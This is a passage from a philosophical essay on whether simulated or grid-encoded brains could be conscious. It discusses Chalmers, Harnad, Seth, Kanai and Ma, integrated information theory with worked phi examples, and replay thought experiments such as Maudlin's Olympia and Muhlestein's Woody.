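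In the second step, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. One person then takes over the work of two, keeping written records, and this is repeated until a single person does all the work. He concludes that if the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation, the experience is preserved too. Anyone who thinks, like Fodor, that a person in the middle breaks the chain of causes will reject this step.

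The third step slows everything down. A slow circuit can't take over part of a fast brain, so the switch experiment doesn't directly apply. Chalmers suggests slowing the whole system first and then using the switch. The change of speed could itself alter experience, but he thinks that would be arbitrary.

One can also try a fading argument about speed. A clerk with a pencil would run even a model of spiking neurons about 10¹⁸ times too slowly, and slowing the replica by 1% at a time would reach that pace in about 4,100 steps. The clocks in the replica's room would slow with her, so she would never report a difference. If her experience faded along the way, she would be wrong about it, like the half-replaced woman.

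This version is less convincing, because some physical processes depend on their pace. If the chemical reactions in a flame happened once a century, the flame wouldn't be hot. Kanai and Ma, who are sympathetic to Chalmers, list "temporal density" among the things that bizarre copies of a brain may lack. Chalmers's arguments give much stronger support for experience in a grid wired into a living body than in stones that someone moves around a desert.

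### Harnad's planets

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that the causal structure of cognition, like that of a furnace, "can be simulated but not implemented computationally". He accepts that a computer can model almost any causal system well enough to explain how it works. But a program can track how every planet pulls on every other without anything in the computer moving in orbit. Unlike an artificial heart, a computational heart doesn't pump blood, however accurate it is. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² isn't round, even though it captures what all circles of radius r have in common.

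According to Harnad, people make an exception for minds only because nobody else can observe a person's feelings. He thinks that feeling may depend on some *dynamical* property, meaning a physical one like motion or heat, which running a program doesn't guarantee. He doesn't insist that this property is brain chemistry, and he allows that something synthetic might have it.

Harnad objects that the dancing qualia argument assumes its conclusion. Chalmers stipulates that flipping the switch can't affect anything the woman does, so she can't report a change. If the switch turned off all feeling, she would still say "I am feeling", but it would no longer be true. He also denies that we can define noticing by its effects, because it feels like something to notice.

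This is a fair reply to a switch that turns all feeling on or off, since afterwards there would be nobody to be mistaken. But Chalmers's switch affects only a tenth of the brain. Unless switching that tenth turns off the woman's whole mind, she is conscious before and after, and her experience changes greatly while every memory, remark and shift of attention stays as it would have been without the switch. Harnad can say that this is still possible, since Chalmers claims only that it is very hard to believe, not that he has proved it impossible.

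A simulated solar system has no gravity acting between its planets because gravity is a particular force. The arrays in the grid brain, however, do affect one another in the pattern that the neurons did. The comparison with planets therefore works only if feeling requires some particular force or quantity besides that pattern, and Harnad doesn't say which.

He also doubts that a brain could be a computational core with sense organs attached, because he thinks sensing and moving involve the brain "through and through". If so, the surgeons' arrays might be unable to do a neuron's job. Chalmers replies to such objections that his principle would then not apply, because the grid brain wouldn't have the same organisation.

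### Seth's living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness depends on being a living organism. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which he co-wrote, describes the theory behind this claim. The brain constantly predicts the state of the body because it has to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. We experience these predictions as feelings, which are good or bad depending on how the body is doing. The paper groups Seth with others who think that a conscious system must have something at stake. A living thing has to keep working to stay alive, so some things matter to it, and on this view a system has no experience if nothing matters to it.

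Seth has argued, much in line with the calculator example, that a simulation keeps only the properties that belong to the level of description it preserves. He claims that consciousness belongs to a level that software leaves out, so his view doesn't depend on the slogan about storms.

The replica is a harder case for this view than a program that only talks. The woman in the grid has an encoded brain that regulates her encoded heart and blood. If she stops drinking water, the pattern that makes up her body will break down, so in that sense she has as much at stake as anyone. But nothing is at stake for the stones in the desert, which are equally secure whether they encode a living woman or a corpse. An array of real cells does need electricity, but even an empty grid would need it, and nothing the woman does helps supply it.

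Whether this matters depends on why staying alive should produce feeling. If feeling comes from a system monitoring its own condition and acting on it, the encoded woman meets the requirement. If it comes from breaking down and rebuilding real matter, she doesn't, because simulated metabolism, like simulated digestion, processes no real matter. Every animal we know to be conscious does both, so we can't learn from observing animals which one produces feeling. Seth's view also has to account for the woman whose brain is a grid but whose body is still alive. She has a real stomach and real thirst to regulate, but the part of her that regulates them no longer metabolises.

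### When a simulation would count

Kanai and Ma try to say what a simulation would need in order to have the experiences of the brain it copies. In outline, their conditions are:

- it is a physical system that really goes through the states, so a stored description of a brain isn't enough;
- its states are its own, meaning that the differences between them affect what it does next and aren't just groupings that an observer chose;
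- its states change as the brain's do, and they would still match if someone interfered with any relevant part inside;
- it includes a counterpart for everything the brain's organisation involves, including the body and its surroundings if they are part of it.

They illustrate the third condition with a machine that has two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and follows the rule

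x(t+1) = y(t)
y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. An outside observer sees only x. Suppose that x and y both start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1. The observer then sees 0, 0, 1, 0. A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs would show the same thing. But if someone changes y from 0 to 1 just before the last step, the machine ends on 1 instead of 0. The table has no y to change, so it fails the test.

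Another device has a separate part for every moment (y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on) and uses each part only once. It also gives the right outputs, up to some fixed number of steps. But holding y at 1 means fixing a whole series of parts in this device, rather than a single part as in the first machine. Kanai and Ma say that this device fails if consciousness depends on a part that persists, but they leave open whether consciousness does depend on one. If it does, a clerk who erases each generation and writes the next on the same page might produce experience, while a clerk who takes a fresh sheet every time would not. It is hard to believe that the woman's experience could depend on whether the clerk reuses the page.

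From these conditions they prove that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, and a simulation has the same organisation as a conscious brain, then it has the same experience. They say themselves that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also prove an approximate version, since no real system will match a brain exactly:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

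This holds if small changes in organisation make only small changes in experience, where the constant L limits how much experience can change for a given change in organisation.

They concede to Searle that following formal rules doesn't by itself produce understanding, and that symbols aren't conscious just because someone interprets them as a mind. A Chinese room that only matches symbols to a rulebook fails their conditions. But they say that if the whole room had the same internal organisation as someone who understands Chinese, Searle would have to explain what was still missing.

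Critics can accept that challenge. Seth would cite metabolism, and Harnad some dynamical property. Each would then have to explain why experience needs that feature, which neither has fully done. Kanai and Ma have a similar gap, because they assume that organisation is enough without arguing for it. They also have no rule for choosing the scale at which to describe a system. This matters when a computer in the grid runs a model of the woman's brain, because the same cells have one organisation when described as a Game of Life and another when described as her brain.

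### Five levels of description

*From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts theories of consciousness by their critical level, the least detailed level of description that includes everything experience depends on. Two systems that match at the critical level have the same experience, even if they differ in finer details. The paper distinguishes five levels, and the table applies them to the two cases that Chalmers's arguments treat differently.

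| Level | What has to match | Grid brain in a living body | Self-contained replica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural | what the system does in response to what it receives | yes | only in code |
| Computational | how it processes information | yes | yes |
| Intrinsic causal structure | how its physical parts constrain one another | possibly, if the arrays connect as the neurons did | depends on the host |
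| Organismic | how it keeps itself alive | the body does, but the brain isn't alive | only in code |
| Organism and environment | how it interacts with its surroundings | yes | only in code |

"Only in code" means that the encoded woman has the feature but the host doesn't. For example, she speaks, digests and picks up her cup, but the stones don't. Someone who puts the critical level at one of these rows still has to decide whether the encoded version counts. The paper suggests that simulated surroundings may not be enough, because a programmed obstacle only imitates the resistance of a real one.

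Computational functionalists put the critical level at the second row, and Seth puts it at the fourth. Chalmers's principle fits the second row best, since it doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. Kanai and Ma also ignore the material, but they focus on the system's own physical parts, so their view is closer to the third row. Harnad's dynamical property must lie below the second row, but he doesn't say where.

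The second and third rows can lead to different conclusions about the same simulated woman. An array of real cells and an ordinary computer can carry out the same calculation, although their physical parts affect one another in very different ways. Anyone who puts the critical level at physical causal structure can't say whether the replica is conscious without knowing what hardware is running it.

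## Integrated information theory's verdict on grids and computers

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most detailed theory in which consciousness depends on the hardware in this way. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, IIT identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration. If IIT is right, two hosts could run the same replica, cell for cell, and differ completely in what they experience.

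### From experience to Φ

IIT is an attempt to work out, starting from experience, what a physical system would need in order to have it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list five features of experience that they consider self-evident. An experience exists for the one who has it, whatever an observer thinks. It is structured, so it can include a red cup on the left. It is specific, which makes it different from all other possible experiences. It is unified, so someone who reads "honeymoon" doesn't have separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". It is definite, so there isn't a second, overlapping experience with slightly less in it.

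IIT turns each feature of experience into a requirement on physical systems. If experience exists for itself, the system's parts must affect one another, not just things outside the system. If experience is unified, the whole must have causal powers that its parts would lack separately. One can accept that experience has these features but doubt that they impose these requirements. Just as the redness of the cup doesn't require red neurons, the unity of what the woman sees may not require an indivisible causal structure in her brain.

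Hendren (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, divides the calculation into six steps, which come roughly to this:

1. Describe the physical units and how each unit's next state depends on the others.
2. Choose a set of units as a candidate.
3. Work out what the set's present state implies about its own previous and next states.
4. Cut the set where a cut makes the least difference, and measure the loss. This number is φ, or small phi.
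5. Compare φ with that of every overlapping set. The winner is a *complex*, and the sets it beats have no experience of their own.
6. Work out what each part of the complex, alone or in combination, implies about the rest, and how these implications overlap. Adding them up gives Φ, or big phi, the amount of experience. The structure they form is supposed to be the experience itself.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the current version of the mathematics in 2023. Tononi and Koch used an earlier version, in which Φ also determined which set was selected. Earlier versions could produce ties, and they allowed 83 different values of Φ for one simple circuit of an AND gate and an OR gate.

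### Two cells

A pair of cells is enough to show how φ works. At each step, cell A copies B, and B takes the opposite of A's state. Writing A first, with 0 for off and 1 for on, the pair goes round a loop:

00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00

Suppose both cells are off. The next state is certain to be 01, so its probability p is 1. Now cut the connection from A to B and feed B random noise instead. B comes on only half the time, so the probability of 01 falls to ½. The loss is

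φ = p × log₂(p/p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

Cutting the connection from B to A loses the same amount of information. The backward calculation also gives 1 bit, because the present state 00 can only have come from 10, and either cut leaves one cell's past state uncertain. The full procedure also corrects for the size of a cut, which this simple version ignores. Neither cell affects itself directly, so neither has any φ alone, and the pair is a complex.

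If each cell copied only itself, cutting the pair apart would lose nothing and φ would be 0. It would also be 0 if A affected B but B never affected A, because cutting the missing connection from B to A would change nothing. A network whose signals only run forwards therefore has no integrated information, even if it recognises faces. Tononi and Koch call such networks zombies, but they think a single light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience.

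In one of their examples, five small groups of units each score 0.19, while the larger system that contains them scores 0.03, so only the small groups are complexes. For the same reason, two people in conversation don't form an additional mind, and neither does the population of the United States. Block's nation of telephone callers would feel no pain beyond what the individual callers feel.

This also suggests that the man in the desert is conscious and that the stones add no further consciousness. The stones affect one another only through him, as he moves them, and his brain presumably has far more integrated information than he and the stones have together.

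### A computer that simulates a brain

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Harnad made much the same point with his example of planets, but he didn't name the property that a simulated mind lacks. According to IIT, that property is the power of a system's physical parts to constrain one another's past and future states. To find out whether a computer has it, one examines the transistors and ignores the code that links their states to a woman and her coffee, so Searle's worry about who interprets the symbols doesn't arise.

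Tononi and Koch suspected that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. The complexes would exist on the very short timescale of the computer's clock and would have little Φ, even if the program tracked every synapse. Tononi and Koch had no calculation to support this at that stage.

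In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a basic stored-program computer that simulates PQRS, a system of four logic gates, with full functional equivalence. The computer keeps its instructions in memory, so changing the memory makes it simulate a different system without rewiring.

A later version of *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports that PQRS is a single complex, with φ above 0 and a structure made up of many parts and relations. The computer has 117 gates, almost thirty times as many units as PQRS, but as a whole it has φ = 0. Some of its components, such as the clock and the memory registers, form small complexes of their own. Their structures are trivial, do not resemble that of PQRS, and would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

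Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. *Only what exists can cause* adds that the sizes of the simulated system and the computer don't matter either, though it sets aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, which imitate the brain's circuits in hardware.

Findlay and colleagues calculated the result for 117 gates, but they extend it to a computer that runs a whole brain by arguing from similar design, since nobody can calculate φ for billions of transistors. They cautiously say that a computer could "possibly" simulate even our neurons without replicating our experience. Their work also shows only what follows if IIT is true, so a computational functionalist can accept every number and treat the result as a reason to reject the theory.

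IIT doesn't require living cells for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. Cerullo's critique of the theory, *The Problem with Phi* (2015), describes the same contrast between neuromorphic hardware and a conventional computer. The difference is that only the neuromorphic device has a physical part in place of each neuron that acts directly on its neighbours.

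*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacks Tononi and Koch's claim about simulated brains, using variations on the gradual replacement of neurons. Chalmers had objected that no known fundamental law would make experience vanish when one neuron is replaced. IIT would be such a law. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that join the halves of the brain. At some point the integrated information of the whole drops below that of each half, and one mind suddenly becomes two. A supporter of IIT can therefore say that the woman's experience could change abruptly at a single replacement, if the replacement parts were small conventional computers, but must still accept that she would go on calling the coffee bitter.

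### An array of real cells

A physically built array of cells is a better candidate for consciousness than an ordinary computer, because neighbouring cells act directly on each other.

In 2015 Larissa Albantakis and Tononi applied the theory to small *elementary cellular automata*, which are rows of two-state cells that follow the same kind of three-cell rule as Bittorio. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. They found that systems with high Φ and many irreducible mechanisms were also likely to have complicated dynamics. They distinguished what happens during a run from what the system *is*, which includes how it would respond in states it never reaches. On their analysis, a small automaton can have integrated information without any creature encoded in it.

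The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought this sort of result refuted the theory. In 2014 he pointed out on his blog that IIT seems to imply that a simple circuit is conscious. All the circuit does is decode Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored or transmitted data. Each output depends on many inputs, so any cut loses a great deal of information. According to the theory, a large enough version would be far more conscious than a person.

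In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson published Tononi's 14-page reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. XOR, written ⊕ in Kanai and Ma's machine, gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Aaronson estimated that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, since cutting a square of n gates in half breaks about √n connections. A million gates would give a Φ of about a thousand, and a larger grid would give a higher one.

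Tononi uses the example of staring at a blank wall to make this easier to believe. Someone doing so experiences extended space while hardly thinking or acting. Parts of the visual cortex are laid out like a grid, and supporters of IIT use such structures to explain why space feels extended. On this account, a grid of gates might experience something like bare spatial extent.

Aaronson objects that we can judge a theory of consciousness only by how well it fits the clear cases, and he regards an idle grid as clearly not conscious. Tononi trusts the theory over that intuition. Intuitions are poor evidence about grids, as they were about crowds and water pipes. But the experimental support for IIT comes from studies of brains, so it gives little independent reason to believe that an idle grid is conscious.

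*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the current version of the mathematics. It uses a ring of two-state cells. Each cell's next state is the XOR of its own state and those of the next two cells clockwise, so it will be on if an odd number of the three are on now. If the ring has at least eight cells and the number of cells isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex in every state. When all the cells are on, Φ is above 2.6×10⁷ for 20 cells and above 1.8×10⁴⁶ for 40.

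In that state the ring never changes. Each cell and its next two neighbours are all on, and three is an odd number, so the cell stays on. Forty such cells would have a Φ of more than 10⁴⁶ because of how they would respond if one of them were switched off. This doesn't show that they would be more conscious than a human being, since nobody knows a human being's Φ, and the known upper limits on Φ grow faster than exponentially with the number of units in a system. Aaronson had expected a line of gates to have a tiny Φ, but he was using an older definition.

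No comparable result answers the question for an array that runs Conway's rule. Even a 5-by-5 array has 33,554,431 sets of cells to compare, and most of them can be partitioned in a great many ways. If the array hosting the replica did turn out to be one large complex, it would have some experience according to IIT, but there are three reasons to doubt that the experience would be the woman's.

Complexes can't overlap, so if the whole array is the complex, the cells that encode her brain can't have a separate experience. The array's single experience would then belong as much to the cells that encode the chair as to those that encode her brain.

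The grid is also wired differently from a brain. A neuron connects to thousands of others, some of them far away, while a Life cell connects only to its eight neighbours, whether it encodes part of a neuron or part of the air. IIT identifies an experience with the structure of such connections in a given state, so an evenly wired grid should have a very different experience from a brain's.

The third reason is that the encoded woman moves. When she crosses the room, her pattern passes to new cells, as a glider's does, while the complex stays where it is.

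The array's experience might therefore be closer to Tononi's blank wall than to the taste of coffee. If so, when the replica said that her coffee was bitter, a conscious system would produce the words, but they wouldn't describe anything it felt. This conclusion isn't certain, because IIT allows many small units to count as one larger unit if that raises φ, just as a neuron made of many molecules may count as one unit. Nobody has shown that a direct grid could never contain groups of cells that match her neurons in this way.

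### The unfolding argument

All these conclusions concern differences that the replica's words and actions would never reveal. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into a general objection, the *unfolding argument*:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with what people report or do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least up to some fixed number of steps. One "unfolds" the loop by building a fresh copy of its parts for each step.
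3. IIT implies that the first network can be conscious and that the second is not.
4. Both networks would give the same reports in every experiment.
5. So no experiment of this kind can support IIT's claim that one is conscious and the other isn't. The theory is either false or untestable.

Kanai and Ma's device, which had a separate part for every moment, was an unfolded network. Tononi and Koch had already accepted in 2014 that such a network could behave just like a human without being conscious, making it a "perfect" zombie. They took this to show that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness in machines.

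The two-cell example gives an even closer comparison. Take another pair, C and D. C changes state at every step, and D changes whenever C is on. With D written first, the two pairs go through these states:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| D and C | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 |

Both pairs are clocks with four states, and they differ only in the order of 10 and 11. In the second clock, C affects D but D never affects C, so its φ is 0, while the first clock has a φ of 1 bit.

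The two clocks are the same machine when described as finite-state automata, which have undivided overall states, but different machines when described as combinatorial-state automata, whose states have separate parts. Critics argue that this creates a dilemma for IIT. If the finite-state description is the right one, IIT gives two answers about the same machine and is refuted. If the parts matter, no test of the clocks' behavior alone could show which answer is right. Chalmers's principle has a similar problem because it also treats the clocks as different, although it doesn't imply that only one of them could be conscious.

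Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2019 that a science of consciousness needn't limit itself to inputs and outputs. Tononi and Koch had proposed testing IIT on one's own experience, for example under anaesthesia, and then on other people, before extending it to machines. Scientists often extend well-tested theories to places they can't reach. But a rival theory could agree with IIT about every human brain and disagree about computers. Tests on people wouldn't favour either theory, so the case for applying IIT to the replica has to rest on IIT's axioms and simplicity.

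*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) argues that the problem applies to many theories besides IIT. An experimenter tests a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's insides with the experience inferred from the system's reports. If the insides can vary while the reports stay the same, one can always find a system for which the prediction and the inference disagree, so the theory is already false. If the prediction and the inference can never differ, as with a theory that ties consciousness strictly to behaviour, no result could count against the theory.

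### Evidence from brains

IIT predicts that a person's brain loses integration when they become unconscious. Researchers have tested this by sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and recording the electrical response. The response is widespread and varied in people who are awake, but it stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. Tononi and Koch report that an index based on this method had distinguished the two conditions in every person tested so far. However, the index isn't Φ, and other theories could also explain why a conscious brain responds in complicated ways.

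The theory also offers an explanation for why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness, even though it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should have little integrated information. A more distinctive prediction is that a cortex whose neurons were almost silent could still be conscious, as long as they could fire.

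A trial with 256 participants tested IIT against global workspace theory, according to which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems. Researchers from both camps agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. IIT had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex, which the researchers didn't find. Global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was also mostly absent. Koch wrote in *Scientific American* that the contest was "left unresolved". He also gave Chalmers wine after losing a bet that scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years.

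In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that experiments had not tested the core of the theory, and that the theory had implausible consequences for simple circuits and other systems. A revised version of the letter appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, along with a reply from Tononi and his colleagues. The trial shows that at least some of the theory's claims about brains can fail a test, so "pseudoscience" is too strong a word for them. The claims about grids and computers are harder to defend, because the trial studied only human brains.

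Supporters of the theory also disagree about how much it has settled. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) concludes that what computers do doesn't make them conscious, but leaves open whether some could be conscious because of what they are.

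## Whether a replayed or scattered computation could be conscious

Integrated information theory and Chalmers's definition of implementation disagree about computers, but under both it matters what a system *would* do in other circumstances. A Life cell must be able to respond correctly to all 512 arrangements of itself and its neighbours, even if only a few ever occur. It is hard to see how arrangements that never occur could affect whether the woman tastes her coffee. Several thought experiments raise this problem by removing the unused possibilities without changing what actually happens.

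### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. *Sufficiency.* For an experience such as a toothache, there is some program and some starting tape such that any machine has the toothache while it runs that program on that tape.
2. *Necessity.* A system has the toothache only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
3. *Supervenience.* Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity have the same experiences, if any, while they do so. Placing an inert object next to one of them, with no effect on it, makes no difference.

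Maudlin rejects what he calls "the ploy of funny instantiation", the idea that water pipes or beer cans are too strange to feel anything. He can't understand how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it no easier to understand how impulses in neurons do.

Maudlin's first machine, Klara, is a Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* describes the moving part as a hose that fills empty troughs and knocks the stoppers out of full ones. In his thought experiment, Klara has a toothache during one run, and Maudlin records what the moving part does during that run and builds a second machine, Olympia, around the recording.

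A mailing-list post, *Re: Implementation*, applies his method to a run of five steps, with only two troughs:

| Step | Trough visited | What it contains | What the machine does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | left | empty | moves right |
| 1 | right | full | empties it |
| 2 | right | empty | moves left |
| 3 | left | empty | fills it |
| 4 | left | full | stops |

Olympia has five troughs in a row, one for each step. Pipes join troughs 0, 3 and 4, which stand for Klara's left trough and start empty. Another pipe joins troughs 1 and 2, which stand for Klara's right trough and start full. An arm travels once along the row, emptying trough 2 and filling trough 4. Because of the pipes, the water matches Klara's at every step.

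Klara's next action always depended on what she found in the trough, but Olympia's arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained. Olympia's computation is trivial, so by the necessity claim Olympia has no toothache.

Maudlin then attaches a spare Klara to every step, ready to take over if the water differs from the recording. The combined machine would respond correctly to any starting tape, so it runs the full program, and by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache. But on the recorded tape none of the spare Klaras moves, so by the supervenience claim they can't affect whether the machine has a toothache. Since it had no toothache without them, it still has none, which contradicts the first conclusion.

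In further versions, some of the spare Klaras are rusty or blocked, so they couldn't take over if needed. If counterfactual sensitivity matters, the toothache depends on rust in machines that never run. Maudlin thinks it more reasonable to give up the computational theory than supervenience.

### Bishop's counter

Mark Bishop (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*. He starts with a machine that Alan Turing described, whose arm cycles through three positions, Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃. A lever can apply a brake that holds the arm in place for a tick. Over 20 ticks, the brake can be on or off in more than a million different sequences, and a simple counter can't reproduce them all.

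But if we know that the brake was on for the first tick and off afterwards, only one history remains:

| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Q₁ | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Q₁ | Q₂ |

We can therefore read the machine's states off a simple counter. Bishop says the same method works for a supposedly conscious robot, provided we record what its sensors receive. By Putnam's proof, a rock could replace the counter, so if going through the right states were enough for experience, every rock would have the robot's experience. Bishop calls this a vicious form of panpsychism, the view that everything has some experience, and rejects the computational theory that leads to it.

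The replica has no outside inputs to record. Requiring counterfactual sensitivity would exclude the counter, as it would the clock and the blinker. Bishop replies, much as Maudlin does, that a lack of alternatives could affect experience only if experience depended on something besides what physically happens.

### Woody

Olympia and the counter look nothing like the machines they replace, so they might lack some important activity. Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, removes this difference by using a physical Game of Life array.

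In Muhlestein's story, researchers scan the brain of a friend called Woody and emulate it, along with a virtual body and surroundings. They send the emulated brain the signals for the smell of roses, then ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. The program takes its random numbers from a stored table, so the researchers can restart from the same point and get exactly the same run.

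They then move Woody to an array of cells. Each cell has light detectors facing its eight neighbours, a logic unit that applies Conway's rule, and a lamp that shines when the cell is on. A clock signal makes all the cells read their detectors at the same moment. The experiment has four steps:

1. Film the lamps while Woody answers the question.
2. Reset the array to its starting pattern.
3. Run it again with the same inputs.
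4. During this second run, project the film onto the array so that every frame exactly matches the lamps beneath it.

The projector can add light without making the array brighter overall. Suppose a detector needs one unit of light to register a neighbour as on. In the first run, a lit cell sends each neighbour four units. In the second, its lamp sends two and the projector adds two. The logic units get the same information and make the same calculations, and Woody gives the same answer.

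However, a cell can no longer signal "off" when the film shows it as on, because the projector's two units are enough by themselves to make it register as on. Removing the right-hand cell of a horizontal blinker, for example, would normally leave the whole grid empty one step later. Under the projector, light still arrives from the missing cell's position, so the cells above and below the centre register three live neighbours and the blinker turns vertical as usual.

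The array therefore no longer has full counterfactual sensitivity. If the researchers asked Woody a different question while the old film was playing, light in the wrong places would soon destroy the pattern. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires full counterfactual sensitivity should say that Woody stops smelling the rose when the projector comes on, even though each logic unit is doing just what it did before.

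Muhlestein adds an input checker, which compares Woody's inputs with the original ones and switches off the projector if they ever differ. The whole system can again respond correctly to any question, so by the same requirement Woody should regain consciousness, even though the checker never switches off the projector.

The checker could also be a person. If the researchers merely promise to turn off the projector before asking anything new, Woody is conscious "to the degree that we keep our promises". If there is no checker or promise, but the machine is so badly designed that they have to turn off the projector to reach the input switch, Woody's experience would depend on the layout of the controls.

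Computational functionalists therefore have two unattractive options. If they require counterfactual sensitivity, they must accept that a projector can remove Woody's experience and an idle checker can restore it, without changing what any cell computes. If they drop the requirement, they have no obvious reason to deny experience to Olympia or Bishop's counter. Muhlestein prefers to reject computational functionalism, and warns readers not to upload their brains just because an emulation says all is well.

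A functionalist can object that each version of the experiment removes only some of the alternatives to the recorded run. The film only adds light, so a cell that is dark in the film could still come on. In Muhlestein's variation with shutters, cells have no lamps and signal "on" by letting in outside light, which falls only on cells that were on in the recorded run. Those cells could still close their shutters, but cells in the dark could never signal "on".

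The checker also monitors only Woody's inputs, while Chalmers's conditions apply to every cell. If someone damaged a cell mid-run, the checker wouldn't detect it, and the projector would hide the damage. By Chalmers's standard, then, the checker doesn't restore the computation. But the researchers could install one that monitors every cell, and this would bring the original problem back. The replica would need that kind of checker anyway, because it has no outside inputs to check.

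### A clamp that does nothing

Under Muhlestein's projector, half the light that reaches a detector comes from the film. Someone could say that this is a real change, since each signal now has two causes instead of one. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) removes this complication by simulating a device that can eliminate the alternatives without adding anything to the activity.

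Their artificial subject has five cortical neurons, *a* to *e*, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Light reaches them through two input nodes, one connected to *a* and one to *b*. Green light activates both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light activates only the node for *b*, and blue light only the node for *a*, so only one neuron fires. The five neurons stand in for whatever larger computation a functionalist thinks is enough for seeing green, since nobody thinks that five simulated neurons see green.

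Gidon and colleagues recorded the voltage of every neuron during green light, then replayed it in two ways. *Feedforward replay* ignores what a neuron is doing and overwrites its voltage. *Feedback replay* uses a voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only if the two differ. With the green recording as the target, the results were as follows:

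| Light shown | Clamp | Current into *a* | Current into *b* | Neurons that fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | on | yes | yes | all five |
| red | on | yes | no | all five |
| green | on | no | no | all five |
| green | off | no | no | all five |

In the last two rows, the neurons fire in the same pattern and from the same causes. But with the clamp on, they would have fired in the "green" pattern whatever light the subject saw. Gidon and colleagues therefore say that the clamp reduces the computation to one fixed sequence, and they call the device a *counterfactual eraser*. If experience depends on the computation, switching on the clamp could change or end the experience even though the clamp injects no current.

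The simulation is useful because it describes the eraser in terms of real equipment. It can't test whether anything was conscious, and its result follows from how a clamp works. In a living brain, the clamp would have to act constantly, because random noise would push the neurons away from their earlier voltages. A deterministic grid has no such noise, so a clamp on every cell of the replica could stay idle for her whole life.

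Gidon and colleagues compare their eraser to a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969). In it, a man named Jones plans to do something wrong. A device in his brain, which he doesn't know about, will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible, even though he couldn't have done anything else. If a clamp monitored all of Jones's neurons instead, a functionalist who thinks consciousness requires alternatives might have to say that Jones acted voluntarily while barely conscious.

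Integrated information theory implies a similar result, because the clamp greatly reduces Φ even while it stays idle. The theory's supporters find this less troubling, since they already accept that a nearly silent cortex could be conscious.

### Keeping counterfactual sensitivity

People resist this view of experience because having an experience seems different from multiplying. A calculator that displays 42 whatever buttons someone presses isn't multiplying, even when they happen to press 6 × 7. Multiplying is an ability, so whether a device multiplies depends on what it would do with other numbers, and nobody finds that mysterious. A toothache, however, seems to be something that happens at a particular time. Muhlestein considers the objection that the Woody argument would also cast doubt on computational accounts of multiplication. The reply is that everyone agrees about the outputs,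 and the dispute is over whether an experience comes with them.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, adds a medical example from the philosopher Colin Klein. Anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, rather than by disabling neurons that weren't going to fire. This fits the view that actual activity is what matters for consciousness, but nobody has tested the effect of disabling only the neurons that were going to stay silent. If someone did, the patient would say the same things whether or not they were still conscious.

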